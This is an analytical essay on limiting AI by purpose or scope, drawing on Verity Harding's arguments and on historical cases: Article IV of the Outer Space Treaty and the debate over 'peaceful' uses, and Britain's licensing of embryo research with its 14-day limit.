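# Limiting AI by purpose and scope, and what space law, embryo research and the early internet show about such limits

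## What it means to limit a technology by purpose or scope

Limiting a technology by purpose or scope means allowing it only for some uses, or building it only for some tasks. Governments have done this with older technologies. In 1967 they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit but still allowed rockets, and in 1990 Britain allowed research on human embryos, under licence, up to the fourteenth day. For artificial intelligence (AI), the questions are whether people should restrict a system to purposes stated in advance, or to a limited range of tasks, and whether such a limit would hold once the system is in use.

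A bank might buy an AI model to answer its customers' questions about cards, accounts and payments. The product runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to write replies, and its makers did not train it only for banking. It can also write software and give medical advice, so a customer who asks about an overdraft fee can then ask about a rash.

The bank could state in its terms of use that the model is for banking questions only. This is a purpose limit, a rule about what people may or may not use a technology for. The model can still discuss rashes as well as it could before, so the rule works only if people follow it or someone enforces it. The bank could instead try to ensure that the system cannot answer questions about rashes, for example by using a small model trained only on banking. This is a scope limit, a rule or design choice that restricts the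 range of tasks a system can perform.

Many products fall somewhere in between, because the easiest way to narrow a general model is to give it a written instruction before every conversation to stick to the subject. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark covering several languages and fields, tested how well language models with such instructions answer questions within their role and refuse others. Every model, including the strongest, fell well short of reliable. Adding wording to the prompt made refusals much better without retraining, and newer models may do better. But a model given an instruction can still do everything it could before, so a bank that relies on one has something closer to a purpose limit than it may think.

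### Permitted purposes and prohibited uses

Purpose limits also differ in how they treat uses that nobody thought of. A permitted-purpose list forbids any unlisted use, while a prohibited-use list allows it.

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is a prohibited-use rule. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from placing in orbit "any objects carrying nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", as quoted in *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The ban does not cover spy satellites, which carry no such weapons.

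Real banking assistants mix the approaches. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes one that applies a prohibited-use list through a guardrail, a component that checks each customer's message for categories such as violent crime, money laundering, requests for private data and political controversy. The assistant also has an intent classifier, which sorts messages by what the customer wants, an agent for payments and an agent for frequently asked questions. This part is closer to a permitted-purpose list, since a request needs an agent to handle it.

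If a bank had only the guardrail, with categories like those, a customer could still get a program that sorts holiday photographs, because the request involves no crime, invasion of privacy or politics. A list of permitted purposes would block that request, but it would also block help with reading a letter from the tax office, which the bank might want to give. Whoever writes a list has to choose whether to risk allowing unwanted uses or blocking wanted ones. The more a system can do, the more uses there will be that nobody has listed as either permitted or prohibited.

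### Why a general system is hard to confine

Specialised AI, also called narrow AI, is built for one task or field, such as predicting how proteins fold. General-purpose AI, such as the bank's model, can perform many different tasks, including ones its maker did not plan for. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has written that the coming technologies are "highly powerful, precisely because they are fundamentally general" (quoted in Mitcham and Fuchs, 2024, a review of his book). If he is right, limiting a system's scope removes some of its value.

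A general technology is also dual-use, meaning that it can serve both civilian and military ends, or both harmless and harmful ones. A rocket that can lift a weather satellite can, with changes, carry a warhead. The bank's model is dual-use too, because it could use the same skill to build a budget calculator for a customer or a copy of the bank's login page for a thief. An inspector can learn what the rocket or the model is able to do, but much less about what its owner intends to do with it.

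Purposes also shift through function creep, the gradual use of a technology or its data for ends other than the stated one, without a new decision. In an example Schneier (2026) relays, almost a quarter of the vehicle apps in one examination sent out details that identify the owner, such as names and precise locations. Data brokers can link these details to driving behaviour, and an investigation by Consumer Reports and the news organisation CalMatters found that lenders and insurers can use the resulting profiles to set loan terms and filter offers. A driver who installed an app to find a parked car did not agree to this in any ordinary sense. Similarly, the bank's chat logs could go from being used to answer questions to being used to score borrowers.

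Stopping any of this requires a chokepoint, such as a licence or a network connection, where someone can block a use. The supplier of the bank's model can cut the connection if the model runs on the supplier's computers, but loses that chokepoint if the bank has downloaded its own copy.

A limit also needs verification, a way for others to learn whether it is being kept. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. Systems like this take time to create. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War, according to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* For the bank, verification could be as simple as letting an outside auditor read a sample of the logs.

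### Harding's argument from history

Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* (2024) is the best-known attempt to draw lessons for AI from older limits on technology. Harding was DeepMind's first global head of policy and now directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University. Her book covers three cases: spaceflight and the Outer Space Treaty; in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which creates embryos outside the body, and the British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock that worked out rules for embryo research; and the internet, including ICANN, which coordinates its names and addresses.

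In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, Harding argues that "all technology is political". In her view, inventions are not neutral until someone uses them well or badly, because politics and culture decide whose work gets money and how a society receives and regulates the result. She is comfortable with an AI that recommends a television programme but much more nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer, and she wants people to be careful about where they let AI in. This is a rough form of purpose limit, and it would apply to the bank's customer with the rash. She does not leave the choice to engineers. In an interview that Marshall (2024) wrote up in *Who's responsible for AI?*, she says that technical knowledge sometimes does not help people decide whether they are happy with a use of AI.

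If money and law already steer a technology, then nobody can dismiss limits merely by saying that technology goes where it goes. This clears the ground for a limit. It gives no reason to expect that a particular one will hold, and for that the cases have to do the work. (*Silicon Sovereigns*, a 2026 review essay, calls them "curious examples" for her purpose.)

In *AI Needs You*, Harding draws four principles from the histories of space, IVF and the internet. The publisher's summary lists them: AI should be peaceful in its intent, embrace limitations, serve purpose and not profit, and rest on societal trust. The chapter titles suggest that peace comes from space, scrutiny from IVF, purpose and profit from the internet before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and trust from the internet after them. A review in the Morning Star matches each case to an AI problem: the space treaty to autonomous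 weapons, the Warnock committee to language models, and the internet to surveillance.

The four principles fit the definitions above to different degrees. Peaceful intent is a loose purpose limit. Embracing limitations calls for limits but doesn't specify them. Purpose over profit concerns the motives of the people who build and sell AI, and societal trust is something that a good limit might earn or need. The bank could not use any of the four to decide what to do about the rash, so they are better read as aims that somebody still has to turn into rules.

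Harding worked out part of this before the book, in *Lessons from history* (2020), which laid out a year's research on four cases, including Europe's ban on genetically modified crops, which is not among the book's three. She treated the space treaty's modesty as a strength: "Its limited nature was a feature and not a flaw." The drafters did not wait until they could foresee everything, so a framework existed by the time anyone stood on the moon. "Limited" here refers to how few matters the treaty settles, not how tightly it binds states on them. Harding also acknowledged that the drafters did not expect spaceflight to become so cheap, or private companies to be able to afford it, and she thought the treaty would probably not last as a framework for the future. A partial rule can thus be written early, but it leaves gaps where the technology later grows.

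Harding also rejects the comparison of AI with the atomic bomb, and she finds talk of human extinction unhelpful because she thinks it hides more pressing concerns. Along with the bomb comparison, she rejects the idea that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. In BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she warns that "we're making it true by using the analogy". Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on her June 2026 essay, in which she writes that AI has no finish line and that leaders who believe in one will follow a single rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Leaders who think this way will see every limit on AI as slowing them down.

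Harding's opponents would answer that the race is real. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Trump had said that "if we don't win, then China wins", according to The New York Review of Books, whose reviewer finds Harding's alternative perhaps a bit too hopeful. The disagreement is about what the other side would do. If a rival will build the dangerous system whatever happens, a country that keeps to a limit puts only itself at a disadvantage, and describing the contest differently will not change that. If the rival is speeding up mainly because it expects to lose otherwise, then talk of a race causes some of the harm, and an agreement could help both countries.

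In an anthology that the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises, Harding argues that competition between nations over AI is inevitable. She prefers to compare it to the space race, in which two enemies competed and still signed a treaty. An article in Lawfare points out that the US government's AI Action Plan also invokes the space race, but to argue that America won and must win again. The United States did reach the moon first, but it had already accepted limits on what it could put into orbit.

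Harding took the argument further in a July 2026 interview with WIRED, Khalili's *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (2026). She said AI companies gain from talk of a race because it makes them look like the only people fit to be in charge. She proposed a coalition of middle powers, such as Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, so that they would not have to side with Washington or Beijing. She expects the current course to lead to too much government control, less safe systems and "a lot of vassal states".

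Limiting a technology by purpose requires someone with the power to stop a use. This is a difficulty for anyone who favours limits, including Harding, because a government with that power can also enforce limits they oppose. Harding's interviewer reminded her that weeks earlier the US government had in effect forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its latest model from the market. She sees the administration's attempt to put export controls on American models as one symptom of arms-race thinking.

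### Five questions to ask of any limit

The limits in space law, embryo research and the early internet differ greatly in kind, and so do the limits proposed for AI. Asking the same five questions about each makes them comparable.

1. What is the stated purpose? "Answering customers' questions about their accounts" is a purpose that a bank clerk could apply. "The benefit of humanity" is one that almost any project could fit.

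2. Where does the line lie? Two people counting to fourteen days will stop at the same place. Two people asked whether a question about paying for an operation is financial or medical may not.

3. Who can stop a breach? This means a named person or body with a chokepoint within reach: a licence to withdraw, a connection to cut, a contract to end. It also matters whether they would lose money or standing by using it.

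4. How does anyone notice a breach? A customer who gets a useful answer about a rash has no reason to complain, and the bank may have no reason to look. Where a breach suits both sides, only someone outside is likely to find it.

5. How does the limit change? The bank may decide openly, after a review, that the model should advise on mortgages too, or its staff may simply start using it that way. A limit that nobody can revise is likely to break when the technology outgrows it, and one that the bank can rewrite alone in an afternoon hardly binds the bank at all.

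## Space law: peaceful purposes and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, limits what states may do on the Moon much more tightly than what they may do in orbit.

### What Article IV forbids

In the first paragraph of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in *Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (United Nations, 2002), states promise not to place objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install such weapons on celestial bodies such as the Moon, or station them in space in any other manner. Because the ban covers only putting weapons in place, it does not apply to a nuclear missile that leaves the atmosphere on its way to another continent. *Common Security in Outer Space and International Law* (Wolter, 2006) reports that both superpowers made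 sure the treaty would not interfere with such missiles, or with satellites for reconnaissance, navigation and surveillance.

The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, installations, fortifications and manoeuvres there, and the testing of any type of weapon. It still allows military personnel to take part in scientific research or other peaceful work, and explorers to use any equipment that peaceful exploration needs. Many early astronauts were serving officers, so without the exception for military personnel the superpowers could hardly have sent anyone.

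Article IV therefore prohibits one use of orbit, stationing weapons of mass destruction there, but permits only one kind of purpose on the Moon, a peaceful one. The difference matters most for conventional weapons, meaning those that do not cause mass destruction. A state that tests a rifle on the Moon breaks Article IV, but a state that puts a jammer or a conventional interceptor missile into orbit does not.

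Other articles fill some of the gap. Article III applies international law to space, including the United Nations Charter and its ban on the threat or use of force between states. Governments have since reaffirmed that this ban holds in space, according to UNIDIR's *Outer Space & Use of Force* (2024). A state that lawfully owns an orbiting weapon would therefore still break the law by attacking with it, except in self-defence. Under Article IX, a state with reason to believe that its plans would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other countries' peaceful activities must consult them first, but the state itself judges whether it has such a reason.

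Enforcement is strong against private firms but not against governments. Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them, so it can block a private launch by refusing a licence. Governments themselves need no licence from anyone. A state can also leave the treaty on a year's written notice, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

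### How "peaceful" came to mean "non-aggressive"

The treaty does not define "peaceful", and the United States, which had pushed hardest for the word, changed its view of it before the treaty existed. On 10 October 1957, less than a week after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the American representative at the United Nations, Henry Cabot Lodge, proposed international inspection to ensure that all launches were for "exclusively peaceful and scientific purposes". Grunert (2021), in *The “Peaceful Use” of Outer Space?*, stresses how much Lodge was offering, since the United States would start without waiting for a deal on any other weapons.

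The Soviet Union rejected the Western proposal. In March 1958 it proposed its own ban on military uses of space, on condition that foreign military bases also be closed. The Western powers replied that linking the two would upset the military balance, according to the U.S. Department of State's official history, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. For a time both sides proposed much the same limit but could not agree on the conditions.

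In these exchanges "peaceful" meant "non-military". Persoz (2023), in *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation*, went through the diplomatic records and found that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Italy and Canada all used the word this way.

The American position changed because the United States wanted to use spy satellites to photograph Soviet missile sites, which is a military use on any ordinary understanding. President Eisenhower's 1959 space policy directed officials to study the phrase "peaceful uses of outer space" and define it "in a manner that would best serve the interests" of the United States (quoted in Grunert). It also noted that peaceful use did not necessarily rule out military applications. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew the following year.

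On 3 December 1962, Senator Albert Gore Sr. brought the new meaning of "peaceful" to the United Nations, telling a General Assembly committee that space should be used only for peaceful purposes, "that is, non-aggressive and beneficial" ones. Until there was general disarmament, he said, an activity should be judged by whether it was consistent with the UN Charter and other international law, not by whether it was military. He added that there was "no workable dividing-line between military and non-military uses of space".

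Gore's last point, the dual-use problem, is worth taking seriously even though the definition began as a way to protect spy satellites. Weather satellites are hard to classify as civilian or military because both farmers and bomber crews use them. But other satellites are easy to classify, such as one built to ram other satellites, which is military.

Reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" makes the word redundant, because the Charter already forbids aggression everywhere, including in space. Persoz bases her main argument on this. During the negotiations, India, Argentina, Japan and others asked for the whole of space, not only the Moon, to be reserved for peaceful purposes, and the superpowers refused. If the superpowers had thought "peaceful" only meant obeying the Charter, they could have agreed without giving anything up. Persoz argues that they refused because other governments would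 have read the word as "non-military", which would have made spy satellites illegal.

The record gives her more support. Hungary called the American meaning "improper", and the Indian delegate regretted it. Soviet and French delegates described the Moon clause as a ban on military use. The Americans themselves wanted to model the treaty on the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which "peaceful" plainly excludes military measures. Most early scholars of space law, including Bin Cheng and Manfred Lachs, took "peaceful" to mean non-military.

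Lawyers on the other side rely mainly on what states did afterwards, since how the parties to a treaty later apply it can count towards its meaning. Under every American space policy since President Carter's, national security activities count as peaceful. France had once spoken of a ban on militarisation, but when it signed the Moon Agreement, a later treaty with few members, it declared that the equivalent clause there only repeated the UN Charter's ban on force. When more than fifty states discussed a possible ban on space weapons in the 2000s, the meeting records included "non-aggressive" military use among peaceful uses. Grunert, a lawyer in the US Air Force, finds that most countries active in space now agree with the American reading.

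Persoz accepts that practice has changed. She argues that governments changed their reading out of fear of their rivals, so their practice reflects who was powerful and should carry less weight than the text. She makes a good case about what the word meant in 1967, but Grunert's account of how governments apply it now is hard to dispute.

Wolter takes a position between them. He argues that the peaceful-use principle covers all of space, because it appears in the preamble and in Articles IX and XI, and that it permits support activities such as reconnaissance. He points out that the military uses governments had in mind in 1967 did not include weapons in orbit. A preamble does not bind states in the way an article does, which weakens this otherwise attractive reading. The drafters also left out a general ban on orbital weapons even though they knew of the idea, since Austria and India had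 complained in 1963 that negotiators had failed to achieve one.

The dispute over what "peaceful" means has limited effect on orbit, because the operative rule there doesn't contain the word. On the Moon, the named prohibitions apply under either reading, so the dispute only affects activities they don't cover, such as a military communications relay, unless that already counts as an "installation".

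### Weapons at the edge of the wording

In the early 1960s rumours reached Washington of a Soviet missile called the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System. It would carry a nuclear warhead into a low orbit and brake before completing one circuit of the Earth. Whether this counts as placing a weapon in orbit depends on how long the weapon must stay there. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026), the lawyer Louisa Handel-Mazzetti explains that states and scholars have widely read Article IV as requiring some permanence, so the ban does not cover a missile that only passes through space, as the Soviet one would. On a more literal reading, a state would break Article IV by firing one with its warhead aboard, but it would then have started a nuclear war, which is far more serious than breaching the treaty. A test flight without a warhead is lawful on both readings.

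Anti-satellite weapons fit the wording even less well. The Soviet Union began testing interceptors in orbit in the late 1960s, and the United States carried out an orbital interception experiment in 1986. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007 with a missile fired from the ground. Russia did the same in November 2021, and the debris endangered the crew of the International Space Station, including its Russian members. None of these weapons was nuclear, and the ground-launched ones were never stationed in space, so Article IV did not apply. Other governments could at most invoke Article IX, which would have required only consultation. After the Russian test, the United States unilaterally pledged not to carry out debris-making tests, a purpose limit it can drop without any other country's agreement.

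A nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Russia is reportedly developing, is the easy case in law because stationing one in orbit would break Article IV. Everyone at a meeting in Geneva in May 2026 agreed on this, according to GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), but they did not settle whether the weapon's mere presence in orbit would also be an unlawful threat of force. Such a weapon would appeal to an attacker because it would damage so many satellites. The explosion sends out radiation that harms any spacecraft in line of sight. It also releases electrons that the Earth's magnetic field traps, and these wear out satellites that pass through them for weeks or years.

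Reports from intelligence services in late December 2025 described another Russian weapon, which the treaty covers less clearly. It would release hundreds of thousands of dense pellets into the orbits used by large constellations such as SpaceX's Starlink. Many of the pellets might be only millimetres across, too small for present tracking systems to detect but heavy enough to ruin a solar panel. Because the weapon is not nuclear, Article IV covers it only if it counts as a weapon of mass destruction, a term the treaty does not define.

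Handel-Mazzetti argues that a weapon that releases a cloud of pellets in orbit can count as a weapon of mass destruction. She starts from a 1948 United Nations definition, which covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect". A pellet cloud would disable satellites across a whole region of space, whoever owned them, and the debris would stay. She reasons that a nuclear explosion in orbit would do the same, so it should not matter that the pellets cause damage mechanically. Her argument also requires the weapon to be stationed in space. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty could apply if a satellite carries the pellets, but it does not apply if a missile releases them on the way up, although the damage is the same.

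The argument is weakest on the meaning of "destructive effect". Everything on the 1948 list kills large numbers of people, while a cloud of pellets destroys satellites. Handel-Mazzetti answers that one should judge the effect by the environment in which the weapon operates. That would bring the treaty up to date, but it is hard to say how much damage should count, since an ordinary anti-satellite test also scatters debris that endangers everybody. A government that wanted to build the weapon would have a respectable legal argument.

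### Finding out what a satellite carries

The Outer Space Treaty's drafters had a model for inspection in the Antarctic Treaty but mostly did not follow it. The Antarctic Treaty bans all measures of a military nature on the continent, and it gives its consultative parties, the states that take part in running it, the right to send observers into any station at any time. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets a state visit another's stations and vehicles on the Moon only after reasonable advance notice and "on a basis of reciprocity". Wolter observes that the reciprocity condition excludes every country that has no stations or vehicles there. The treaty provides no right to inspect objects in orbit.

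The United States had earlier insisted on inspections, which the Soviet Union refused, but it dropped the demand as both countries became able to watch launches for themselves. In October 1963, the General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. According to the U.S. Department of State, the United States supported the resolution without any verification because officials judged that American tracking systems could detect launches and devices in orbit. However, detecting a satellite does not show what is inside it, and the GCSP report makes the same point about today's far better tracking.

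The Geneva meeting of officials and outside experts looked for ways round this. One participant described the treaty as "an arms control treaty without a verification regime". Inspectors could examine a payload at the launch site if the launching state consented. In orbit, an inspecting satellite could approach another and measure the radiation it gives off. Several experts thought a single satellite could do this without the owner's cooperation by using a gamma spectrometer, which only receives radiation. X-raying the target requires two inspecting satellites in a straight line with it, which is practical only if the owner agrees to keep the target still. In general, the closer an inspecting satellite gets, the less time it needs.

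Several participants concluded that verification was difficult but increasingly feasible, and that it would require combining several methods. Instruments would have to distinguish a warhead from a legitimate nuclear power source, which participants thought possible with enough attention to shielding and distance. The political obstacles seemed greater. A satellite that approaches a rival's spacecraft without permission could set off a crisis. Few countries have advanced tracking, and some participants expected adversaries to dismiss an American-led finding as rigged. The most popular idea was so to pool national and commercial data through an international body. Few participants thought states would negotiate a formal verification protocol at present.

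Even imperfect inspection could deter a state from breaking the ban if it expects to lose by being caught. The report cites the Vela satellites, which the United States placed more than 100,000 kilometres up to watch for nuclear tests that would break the 1963 test-ban treaty. But a nuclear explosion is much easier to detect from a distance than an unexploded warhead inside a satellite.

### The American weapons of September 2026

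On 14 September 2026 the US Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, told a conference that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend its forces. Smith (2026), in *Meink*, reports that when the host asked for more detail, Meink would only repeat that the phrase "was very well thought out". The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, confirmed that the service was operating the weapons. Novelly (2026), in *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit*, reports that he attributed the disclosure to Russian and Chinese advances.

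The government has not disclosed what the weapons are, how many there are or when they were launched. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suggested they may be jammers, which interfere with a satellite's signals without creating debris. She assumes the United States has jammers, as Russia and China do. Officials speak of defence, but West (2026) notes in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* that Space Force doctrine defines "space control" to include offensive operations.

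West also explains that the announcement did not admit a breach of international law, which contains no general ban on conventional weapons in Earth orbit. Nothing in the disclosure suggests weapons of mass destruction. Grunert had written five years earlier that Article IV permits whatever it does not name. The UN Charter and the law of armed conflict still limit the use of these weapons.

The space-law scholar Alexander Simmonds nevertheless worries that the deployment could signal a weakening of the law (*Space weapon deployment could signal ‘watering down’ of law*). Lele (2026), in *The dilemma of space weaponization*, says that no major power had openly acknowledged deploying weapons in space before, and sees a departure from decades of self-restraint. Article IV itself is as strong as it was, but the expectation that grew up around it has weakened. States had been expected to keep weapons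 out of orbit, or at least not to admit to having them there. Nobody outside the government knows when the weapons went up, so it is hard to say how much of the earlier restraint was real rather than just silence about deployments.

Governments have tried for decades to turn the expectation of peaceful use into a rule. The UN General Assembly has regularly passed a resolution on preventing an arms race in space since the 1980s, and in 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing any weapons there. The United States objects that the draft treaty does not properly define a weapon in space or provide for verification, and that Russia and China have built such weapons. In 2025, only the United States and Israel voted against the annual resolution (Raju 2026, *Space security governance*). A new UN working group spent its first session that year arguing about procedure.

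The United States' objection about verification is hard to reconcile with its acceptance in 1963 of a ban that had no verification. But the cases differ, because a nuclear warhead is a particular kind of object that gives off radiation, while a conventional space weapon may be an ordinary satellite put to bad use. Raju gives the example of a spacecraft with a robotic arm for removing debris, which could use the same arm to damage a rival's satellite. Inspecting such a spacecraft would do little to show whether it was a weapon.

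More weapons are likely. The planned American missile-defence system, Golden Dome, includes interceptors based in space, and Meink said in the same speech that these interceptors had gone from contract to flight-ready hardware in under a year. Samson fears that Russia and China will use the disclosure to justify their own programmes, and that the United States has the most to lose from a conflict in orbit because it depends most on satellites. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) said that the treaty needs updating, but most people at the Geneva meeting thought reopening the text was politically unrealistic.

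### Whether the treaty caused the restraint

In the nearly sixty years since the treaty took effect, nobody has publicly shown that any state has stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. As far as anyone can tell without inspecting satellites, that ban has held. The ban on military bases on the Moon has hardly been tested, because no country has built a base of any kind there. Article IV never restricted spy satellites, missiles passing through space or conventional weapons in orbit, so their spread does not violate the treaty, though one could well argue that the treaty should have been stronger.

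It is harder to show that the nuclear ban held because of the treaty. In 1963, before there was a treaty, the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet foreign minister had already said that his government wanted an agreement against them. Both countries already had ground-based missiles that could reach each other. Wolter finds that each wanted above all to stop the other from gaining a military advantage in space. Persoz sees a similar motive behind the rule for the Moon. After a Soviet probe landed there in 1966, neither side could know who would get people there first or what they might find, so each could give up an advantage it might never gain in exchange for denying it to the other.

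Conventional weapons offer a rough comparison, since the same states faced no ban on putting them in orbit. If the treaty were the only source of restraint, those states should have deployed conventional weapons there quickly and openly. They did test interceptors, but none admitted to keeping weapons in orbit until 2026. Some of the restraint therefore had other causes, perhaps fear of debris or of how rivals would respond. That restraint has now visibly broken down for conventional weapons but not for nuclear ones, which is consistent with the written ban having had some effect. But a nuclear weapon in orbit has also been less useful than a jammer, and the comparison cannot show whether the ban or this difference in usefulness explains the outcome.

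The treaty probably mattered because it turned a statement of intention, which a later president or premier could have withdrawn in a speech, into an obligation that every other party can invoke. The American draft of 1966 covered only celestial bodies, but the United States accepted the Soviet preference for including all of space. The concession was small, given what Stevenson had already said, but it meant that the commitment no longer depended on American policy.

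Harding's praise for the treaty's modesty fits this history fairly well. The drafters got agreement by leaving out whatever either superpower wanted to keep. The drawback was that, for most of the ban's history, neither had to give up a weapon it badly wanted.

That may have changed. The Geneva participants listed reasons why a state might now want a nuclear weapon in orbit, including armed forces' reliance on large satellite constellations. Thousands of small satellites are hard to destroy one at a time, but a single nuclear explosion could disable many of them. Some participants therefore wanted to make satellites more resistant to radiation, so that the weapon would be less useful. If Russia could put such a weapon in orbit and still doesn't, this will be better evidence for the treaty than the whole of the Cold War, though Russia also has another reason to hold back, since the radiation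 would damage its own satellites.

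## Embryo research: licensed purposes and the 14-day limit

In Britain, even a state laboratory needs a licence to create or keep a human embryo outside the body, whereas a government can launch a satellite without a licence from anyone. Parliament made unlicensed embryo work a crime in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began in 1991 and was the first body of its kind in the world, according to HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026).

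The law grew out of the advice of a committee that ministers set up in 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born. Its sixteen members, chaired by Mary Warnock, included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and a leading embryologist, Anne McLaren. The Department of Health & Social Security published their conclusions in July 1984 as the *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*. The committee considered a licensing body by far its most urgent recommendation, because the others could have no practical effect without one.

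### One project's route to a licence

In 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the HFEA to let her team edit genes in human embryos. She wanted to find out which genes an embryo needs in its first week. This might help explain why so many pregnancies fail. No national regulator had approved gene editing in embryos before.

Her project first had to serve one of the permitted purposes listed in Schedule 2 of the Act. By 2015 the list covered infertility, miscarriage and the development of embryos, and her project could contribute to all three. A company could not have applied to test cosmetics on embryos, because no purpose on the list covered it.

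The HFEA must also find that the research needs human embryos. If mice would answer the question, the project does not qualify, even if its purpose is on the list. Niakan's team could argue that human embryos might behave differently from mouse embryos, and they did. When the researchers disabled a gene called OCT4, the human embryos stopped developing normally at an earlier stage than mouse embryos do.

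According to HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*, outside scientists review each application, and the project must need the number and types of embryos requested. If the reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory, meet the team and go through the protocols. A Licence Committee then decides whether to grant the licence.

In early 2016 the committee approved Niakan's application, on condition that a research ethics committee also agreed. Her team would use embryos that IVF patients had donated, and would stop after seven days. A research licence covers one project, on one site, under one named supervisor, for at most three years. A team that wants to use its embryos to answer a different question has to apply again, which makes function creep difficult.

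A time limit also applies to every project, whatever its purpose. The HFEA cannot license keeping an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, an early sign of the body's layout. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of fourteen days, not counting any time the embryo is frozen. Working without a licence carries up to two years in prison, and keeping an embryo past the limit carries up to ten.

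A scientist who wanted to break these rules would also need embryos, and almost all of those come from fertility clinics, which hold their own HFEA licences and could lose them. The HFEA is weaker against smaller breaches, because it can suspend or remove a licence but cannot impose a fine. It has asked for the power to fine, mainly to deal with clinics.

### Why fourteen days

About six days after fertilisation an embryo begins to attach to the womb, and it finishes around a week later. On the fourteenth or fifteenth day, cells heap up at one end of a flat disc inside the embryo to form the primitive streak. Sometimes two streaks form in one disc, and this stage is the last at which identical twins can arise. Before then, nobody can say whether the embryo will become one person or two. The Warnock committee therefore took the streak as the start of the embryo's individual development.

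The committee wrote that development is continuous and that no single stage marks the point where research must stop, but that "some precise decision must be taken" to calm public anxiety. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested seventeen days, when the nervous system begins to develop. People who thought only pain mattered could accept a limit of around three weeks, or later. The Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation, and some groups wanted to stop at its beginning. The British Medical Association suggested fourteen days, which was late enough for much of the research and just early enough to avoid the primitive streak.

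Warnock (2017) later explained why the committee chose a number of days instead of a stage of development. If the law had named a stage, a scientist on trial could have argued that this particular embryo was developing unusually slowly, and each case would have needed experts to settle it. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, and an inspector can check the laboratory's records. (Whether anything in AI is as easy to count is another matter.)

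### Objections from both sides

Some critics call the 14-day limit arbitrary, and Warnock partly agreed. She wrote that the number could have been slightly different, though the committee did not choose it at random. She argued that a workable law needs a fixed point and that any nearby number would have served about as well. Her argument is a good answer to someone who wants no number at all, but a weaker one to a scientist who wants sixteen days, since by her own account sixteen might have done just as well in 1984.

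Warnock accepted that scientists could learn a surprising amount from two or three more days of research, but in 2017 she still wanted to keep the 14-day limit for the time being, for reasons she said were entirely political. Opponents had always warned of a slippery slope, and she thought only a fixed limit could prevent one. She also feared that scientists might lose what they had gained since 1990 if the law were reopened.

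Other critics think any research that destroys embryos is wrong, so a fourteen-day limit does not meet their objection. Three members of the committee took this view in a formal dissent. They argued that an embryo, unlike an egg or a sperm, will grow into a person in the right environment. They thought it wrong to create something with that potential and then deliberately destroy it.

The majority asked how it is right to treat an embryo, and declined to say when a person begins or to try to prove the dissenters wrong. It concluded that the embryo has a special status that calls for legal protection but can be weighed against the benefits of research. Four more members accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee backed creating them by only nine to seven. Parliament also allowed it.

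The three dissenters also expected limits on the time and type of research to erode, and feared that clinics would produce extra embryos on purpose, making "spare" a euphemism.

### How the list of purposes grew

The dissenters were right about the type of research. The 1990 list had five purposes: treating infertility, understanding congenital disease, understanding miscarriage, improving contraception, and detecting faulty genes or chromosomes in embryos before implantation. All five concerned having children or avoiding it. Ministers could add purposes through regulations, but only for research that would increase or apply knowledge about embryos or disease.

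They used this power in 2001. In 1998, American scientists had isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body and might one day replace damaged cells, but growing new nerve cells for people with Parkinson's disease was not on the 1990 list. The new regulations added research into how embryos develop, research into serious disease, and using such knowledge to develop treatments. The House of Commons approved them by 366 votes to 174.

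The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* rewrote the list as eight "principal purposes". It also allowed licences for embryos that mix human and animal material, and for basic research that might only later help with serious disease. The 1990 Act had forbidden researchers to alter the genes of an embryo's cells unless regulations said otherwise. The 2008 Act left this ban out of the rules for research, a less noticed change that mattered a great deal to Niakan.

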